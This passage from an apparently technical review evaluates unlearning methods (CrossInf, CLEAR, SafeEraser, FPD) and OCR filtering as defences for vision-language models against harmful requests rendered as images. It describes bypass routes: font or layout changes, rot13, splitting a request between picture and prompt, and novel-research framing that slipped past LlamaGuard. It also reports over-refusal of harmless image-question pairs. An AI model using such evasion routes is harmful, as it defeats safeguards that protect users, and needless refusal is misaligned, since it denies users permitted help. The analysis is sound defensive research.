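| Ordinary unlearning | 69.2 / 16.3 | 57.7 / 19.2 | 64.4 / 39.4 |
| CrossInf, $k=50$ | 62.5 / 0.0 | 42.9 / 0.0 | 3.8 / 0.0 |
| CrossInf, $k=30$ | 47.1 / 0.0 | 63.5 / 0.0 | 22.1 / 0.0 |
| CrossInf, $k=10$ | 76.0 / 1.9 | 13.5 / 0.0 | 98.1 / 0.0 |

The fall in the classifier score is the best evidence for CrossInf. The score fell to zero in eight of the nine runs and to 1.9%, or about two responses, in the ninth. The result hardly depends on $k$, and the drops are too large to be due to chance.

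LlamaGuard misses many unsafe responses, but that alone probably can't explain the zeros. If it misses 74% of them, as the human ratings suggest for responses after unlearning, the chance that it would miss ten out of ten is only about 5%. On a set of about 100 images, a score of zero therefore suggests that fewer than a tenth of the responses were unsafe. This reasoning fails if LlamaGuard consistently misses a particular type of unsafe answer. One harmful answer that it labelled safe, the reply framed as research for a novel, came from a LLaVA-1.5 model repaired with CrossInf.

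The non-refusal scores are much less convincing. Balaji and colleagues report that they fell from 69.2% to 47.1% for LLaVA-1.5, from 57.7% to 13.5% for InstructBLIP and from 64.4% to 3.8% for IDEFICS. Each reduced score is the lowest of three results, and they chose $k$ from the scores on the same images they used to report these results. A company could not choose $k$ this way because it wouldn't have the attacker's images.

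A fairer test uses the values they chose for their other experiments, which were 50 for LLaVA-1.5 and 30 for the other two. None of these is the value they picked for the varied images. With these values, LLaVA-1.5 scores 62.5%, InstructBLIP 63.5% and IDEFICS 22.1%. Only IDEFICS clearly refuses more often than it did without the repair. InstructBLIP does slightly worse and LLaVA-1.5 slightly better, but each difference is six or seven responses and could be chance.

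Even that result comes from a single run. Two runs of ordinary unlearning on IDEFICS that should have matched differed by 28 points on typed prompts. The drop from 64.4% to 22.1% is larger, but repeating the experiment a few times would show how much of the drop is due to CrossInf.

Balaji and colleagues explain the effect of $k$ by dilution. They argue that because CrossInf adds blocks in order of influence, further blocks weaken the training signal beyond some point. This fits LLaVA-1.5 and IDEFICS, whose scores fall and then rise as $k$ grows towards 100, where the method becomes ordinary unlearning. InstructBLIP's score rises from 13.5% to 63.5%, falls to 42.9% and rises again to 57.7%. Dilution can't explain the fall, though variation between runs could.

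It is also unclear whether the ranking of blocks matters. CrossInf changes both which blocks are trained and how many. Training a random 30% of blocks might work equally well, but Balaji and colleagues do not report this control.

### Neither a refusal nor a harmful answer

At $k=10$, 98.1% of IDEFICS's responses contained no refusal phrase, yet LlamaGuard flagged none of them. The model apparently wasn't helping the attacker. It may have described the image, misread it or written nonsense.

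Broken output would explain this well. If training a small share of the blocks is enough for the ascent term but not for the refusal term, the model will lose the harmful answer without learning a sensible reply to replace it. LLaVA-1.5's loops of "I don't know" after the repair fit this explanation, although they were replies to typed questions.

For safety, it may not matter whether the model refuses or gets stuck repeating itself, because an attacker learns nothing either way. But it would be a problem for other users if harmless pictures of text also caused the repetition, such as a photo of a menu that someone wants translated.

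Balaji and colleagues tested usefulness in two ways, and neither covers this case. They gave the varied images only to models unlearned on typed text, and tested those models with typed questions from TruthfulQA. Accuracy stayed within a percentage point of ordinary unlearning, but it was so low to begin with that the comparison is not very informative. They also tested models with questions about photographs, but only models unlearned on images. After CrossInf, LLaVA-1.5 answered 74.4% correctly and InstructBLIP 79.7%, both close to their original scores. IDEFICS answered 31.7% correctly, which they compare with 11.5% after ordinary unlearning. Their other run of ordinary unlearning reached 28.5%, so CrossInf may have contributed only a small part of that gain.

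Reading the hundred or so responses from each model would show how many were broken, how many were refusals that used none of the listed words, and how many were harmful answers that LlamaGuard missed.

### The same pattern with typed prompts

CrossInf can also be used in the other direction, with unlearning on images and a probe set of typed prompts. These are the results on the 72 typed test prompts, again with the non-refusal score first:

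| Model | Ordinary unlearning | CrossInf |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 40.3 / 13.9 | 43.1 / 1.4 |
| InstructBLIP | 3.1 / 2.8 | 5.9 / 0.0 |
| IDEFICS | 31.9 / 9.7 | 27.8 / 0.0 |

The classifier score again fell to zero or close to it, while the non-refusal score barely moved. For LLaVA-1.5, Balaji and colleagues emphasise a 90% reduction in the classifier score, from ten responses flagged by LlamaGuard after ordinary unlearning to one after CrossInf. They also write that CrossInf cannot overcome a ceiling set by LLaVA-1.5's design, a claim that fits the non-refusal score.

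So CrossInf seems to make harmful answers rarer in both directions and in all three models, but it hasn't been shown to make the models recognise and decline a rendered request.

### Unlearning on typed text and images together

The most direct alternative is to include images in the forget set. In *CLEAR*, Dontsov, Korzh and colleagues (2024) created typed biographies and computer-generated portraits for 200 invented authors. They concluded that unlearning both together works better than unlearning either alone.

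Their overall comparison of methods also shows how easily the training damages knowledge the model should keep. A model that had learned all the authors scored 0.35 on the forget set, and one that had never learned the authors in that set scored 0.19, so 0.19 is the target. Gradient ascent and three other methods scored 0.00 on the forget set, but they also scored 0.00 on the authors the model should have remembered. A loss with the same three parts as the one Balaji and colleagues used lowered the forget-set score to 0.25, about 60% of the way to the target, and left the score for remembered authors unchanged at 0.51.

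Data for unlearning harmful content take a lot of work to produce. *SafeEraser* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,400 harmful pictures, 600 harmless ones, and 28,800 questions and answers about them. Language models generated much of the text, but people checked the keywords, pictures, questions and answers. Training on images is also much slower than training on typed text.

The benchmark includes a test that would be just as useful for rendered text. Chen and colleagues took the typed questions from the forget set, paired them with harmless pictures and counted how often the model refused. For LLaVA-1.5, in percent:

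| Training | Unsafe answers to new harmful pairs | General image tests | Harmless pairs refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5 | 64.4 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 15.3 | 100 |
| Preference optimisation | 0.1 | 63.7 | 100 |
| Preference optimisation with harmless pairs added | 0.2 | 64.4 | 30.3 |

Preference optimisation here trains the model to prefer a refusal. The trained model gave almost no unsafe answers and its score on general tests hardly changed (first two columns), but it also refused every harmless pair. So it had learned to react to the wording of the questions and not to how the pictures changed their meaning. The general tests didn't detect this because they use different questions. Stable scores on ordinary photographs would therefore be weak evidence that an unlearned model still answers harmless rendered text.

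The 100% for gradient ascent probably has another cause. That model was most likely producing nonsense for everything, since it never refused a harmful question in recognisable words and its answers shared no wording with the original model's.

Adding the harmless pairs to the training data, with the original model's answers, reduced refusals of reasonable questions to 30.3%. This is a large improvement, but the rate is still high, and the training required another 9,600 examples. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that unlearning pictures of weapons might also make a model worse at recognising tools or sports equipment, but does not test this.

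These joint-training results come from portraits, photographs and generated pictures paired with typed questions. They give reason to expect that including images in the forget set would help, but they don't show that the effect extends to text shown as an image.

Training only the parts that handle images is faster but leaves more of the knowledge in place. In *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2025) freeze the language model and train the image encoder and projector, which cut training time by more than half. They want the model to stop giving a person's details when shown a portrait, but still give them when the name is typed. On LLaVA-1.5, accuracy on questions with a portrait of a forgotten person fell from 45.8% to 29.8%, while accuracy on typed questions fell only from 38.4% to 35.8%. Brief retraining on some of the forgotten portraits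 brought back very little of the knowledge.

To remove the details altogether, Wang and colleagues suggest following this with ordinary unlearning in the language model. A name printed in a picture could still get past both steps, because the first trains the model not to recognise a face and the second trains it not to respond to a typed name. Wang and colleagues tested resistance to retraining but not to rendered questions.

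### Adding rendered copies of the forget set

Images of rendered text are easy to make. A short program can print each typed request in the forget set on a white square and keep the same harmful answer and refusal, so no one has to find pictures or write questions. This removes much of Balaji and colleagues' reason for unlearning on only one kind of input, but they didn't try unlearning with these images.

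In the closest experiment, from 2024, unlearning FigStep images protected LLaVA-1.5 less well against other attacks than unlearning typed text did. Rendered copies would therefore have to vary in font, size, layout and wording, and the typed examples should stay in the forget set because they cover a wider range of subjects.

Training could cover many text styles without adding steps if a style were chosen at random each time a request came up. Balaji and colleagues train for 1,000 steps of two examples, so the model sees each of the 1,500 typed requests once or twice. Printing every request in 11 styles and showing each image once would take 8,250 steps. Using images would make each step slower in either case.

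If every rendered example in the training data leads to a refusal, the easiest thing for the model to learn is to refuse all pictures of text. The benign prompts used for the KL penalty should therefore also be rendered as images, in the same fonts and layouts. *SafeEraser*'s harmless pairs suggest that this would reduce unnecessary refusals but not eliminate them.

A proper test would keep some styles out of the training data. If a model trained on ten styles also refuses requests in an eleventh, the unlearning extends beyond the styles used in training. Otherwise, an attacker could get around it by changing the font or framing.

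### Changing what the model learns to answer

A refusal can hide an answer without removing it, so another approach is to train the model to give a different kind of answer. Gu and colleagues do this with FPD, after which the model gave wrong answers about the invented people instead of refusing, as it did after other methods.

FPD uses two copies of the original model, a frozen teacher and a student that learns from it. Both receive a question from the forget set together with its private answer. Inside the teacher, each layer has a feed-forward network, a part of the model where researchers think much factual knowledge is stored. For an input $h$, it computes activations $a$ and turns them into an output:

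$$a=\phi(hW_{gate})\odot(hW_{up}),\qquad \text{output}=aW_{down}$$

Here $\phi$ is a fixed function and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. FPD finds the activations with the largest absolute values and sets them to zero. In a question with a picture, it looks at the activations from the image. In a typed question, it looks at those from key words in the question and the answer. The teacher's predictions then contain less of the private fact, and the student learns to match them:

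$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,D_{KL}(p_{tar}\,\|\,p_\theta;\,D_f)+\mathcal{L}_{CE}(D_r)$$

where $p_{tar}$ is the altered teacher's prediction and $p_\theta$ the student's. The second term is ordinary training on people the model should remember.

Say the original model gives "rye" an 80% probability as the flour in Aunt Rosa's plum cake. With some activations silenced, it might give "rye" 3% and "wheat" 60%. The student learns these new probabilities, so it answers as a model might if it had to guess. Because the replacement answer comes from the model's own predictions, it requires a smaller change than a stock refusal, which the model would hardly ever have written.

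Gu and colleagues ran the control that is missing for CrossInf. When they silenced the same number of activations at random, the targets contained much more private information and the student forgot less. Silencing large activations therefore works better than silencing random ones, though a large activation doesn't necessarily hold anything private. On Qwen3.5-9B, the method silences half of the activations from the image, so it isn't very precise.

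On typed questions, Gemma4-E4B still gave 44% of the private answers when the teacher silenced only activations from the question, compared with 7.3% for the full method. FPD also restores the teacher's original predictions at the positions of the answer's key words, which limits side effects. Without that step, accuracy on questions about people the model should remember fell from 63.3% to 58.4%.

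Even the full method damages abilities the model should keep. Gemma4-E4B's average on two general image tests fell by about a seventh, from 46.5% to 39.8%, though training on "I don't know" lowered it further, to 35.1%. Its accuracy also fell for people who were not meant to be unlearned, from 83.1% to 57.8% on questions with a portrait and from 80.8% to 63.3% on typed questions.

FPD is the only one of these alternatives tested directly on rendered questions, and it retained a larger share of the private answers there than on direct questions. Silencing the activations that come from portraits evidently misses some of those that come from pictures of words. The training could include rendered questions so that the teacher silences their activations too. Gu and colleagues haven't tried this, nor have they applied FPD to harmful requests, where there is often no single private word to replace.

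### Reading the text before the model does

A company could also leave the model as it is and check any text in an uploaded picture before the model processes it. Optical character recognition (OCR), the software that makes scanned documents searchable, extracts the text, and a filter can then check it as it would a typed request. Neither Balaji and colleagues nor Gu and colleagues tested this.

A system could also give the extracted text to the unlearned model as a typed question, without the picture. Typed unlearning was meant for this kind of input and worked well on it, so plain requests should mostly fail. But if the varied images succeeded because of their wording, extraction would preserve that wording and would not help.

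Some requests would also get past the extraction step. A request in rot13 is extracted as meaningless letters, which the filter has to decode. The VLM might be able to read faint or distorted writing that the OCR software can't. An attacker can also split a request between the picture and the typed prompt, so the filter has to check both together.

False alarms could be the larger practical problem, since most pictures of text are harmless. Suppose users upload 100,000 images, and 100 of them contain a harmful request. A filter that catches 90% of those and wrongly stops 1% of the rest would block 90 harmful images and 999 harmless ones. Many of the harmless ones would be warning labels, news reports and pages from school chemistry books, which contain the same words as a dangerous request.

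A second filter, such as LlamaGuard 4, could check the model's answers. Judging by the human ratings, LlamaGuard 4 would miss about half of the unsafe ones. It could still be worth having, because an attacker would have to get a request past the text filter and an answer past LlamaGuard.

Filters are easy to update when a new trick appears, and they don't damage the model's other abilities. They also don't remove any knowledge from the model. They can protect an online service that checks every request, but anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without them.
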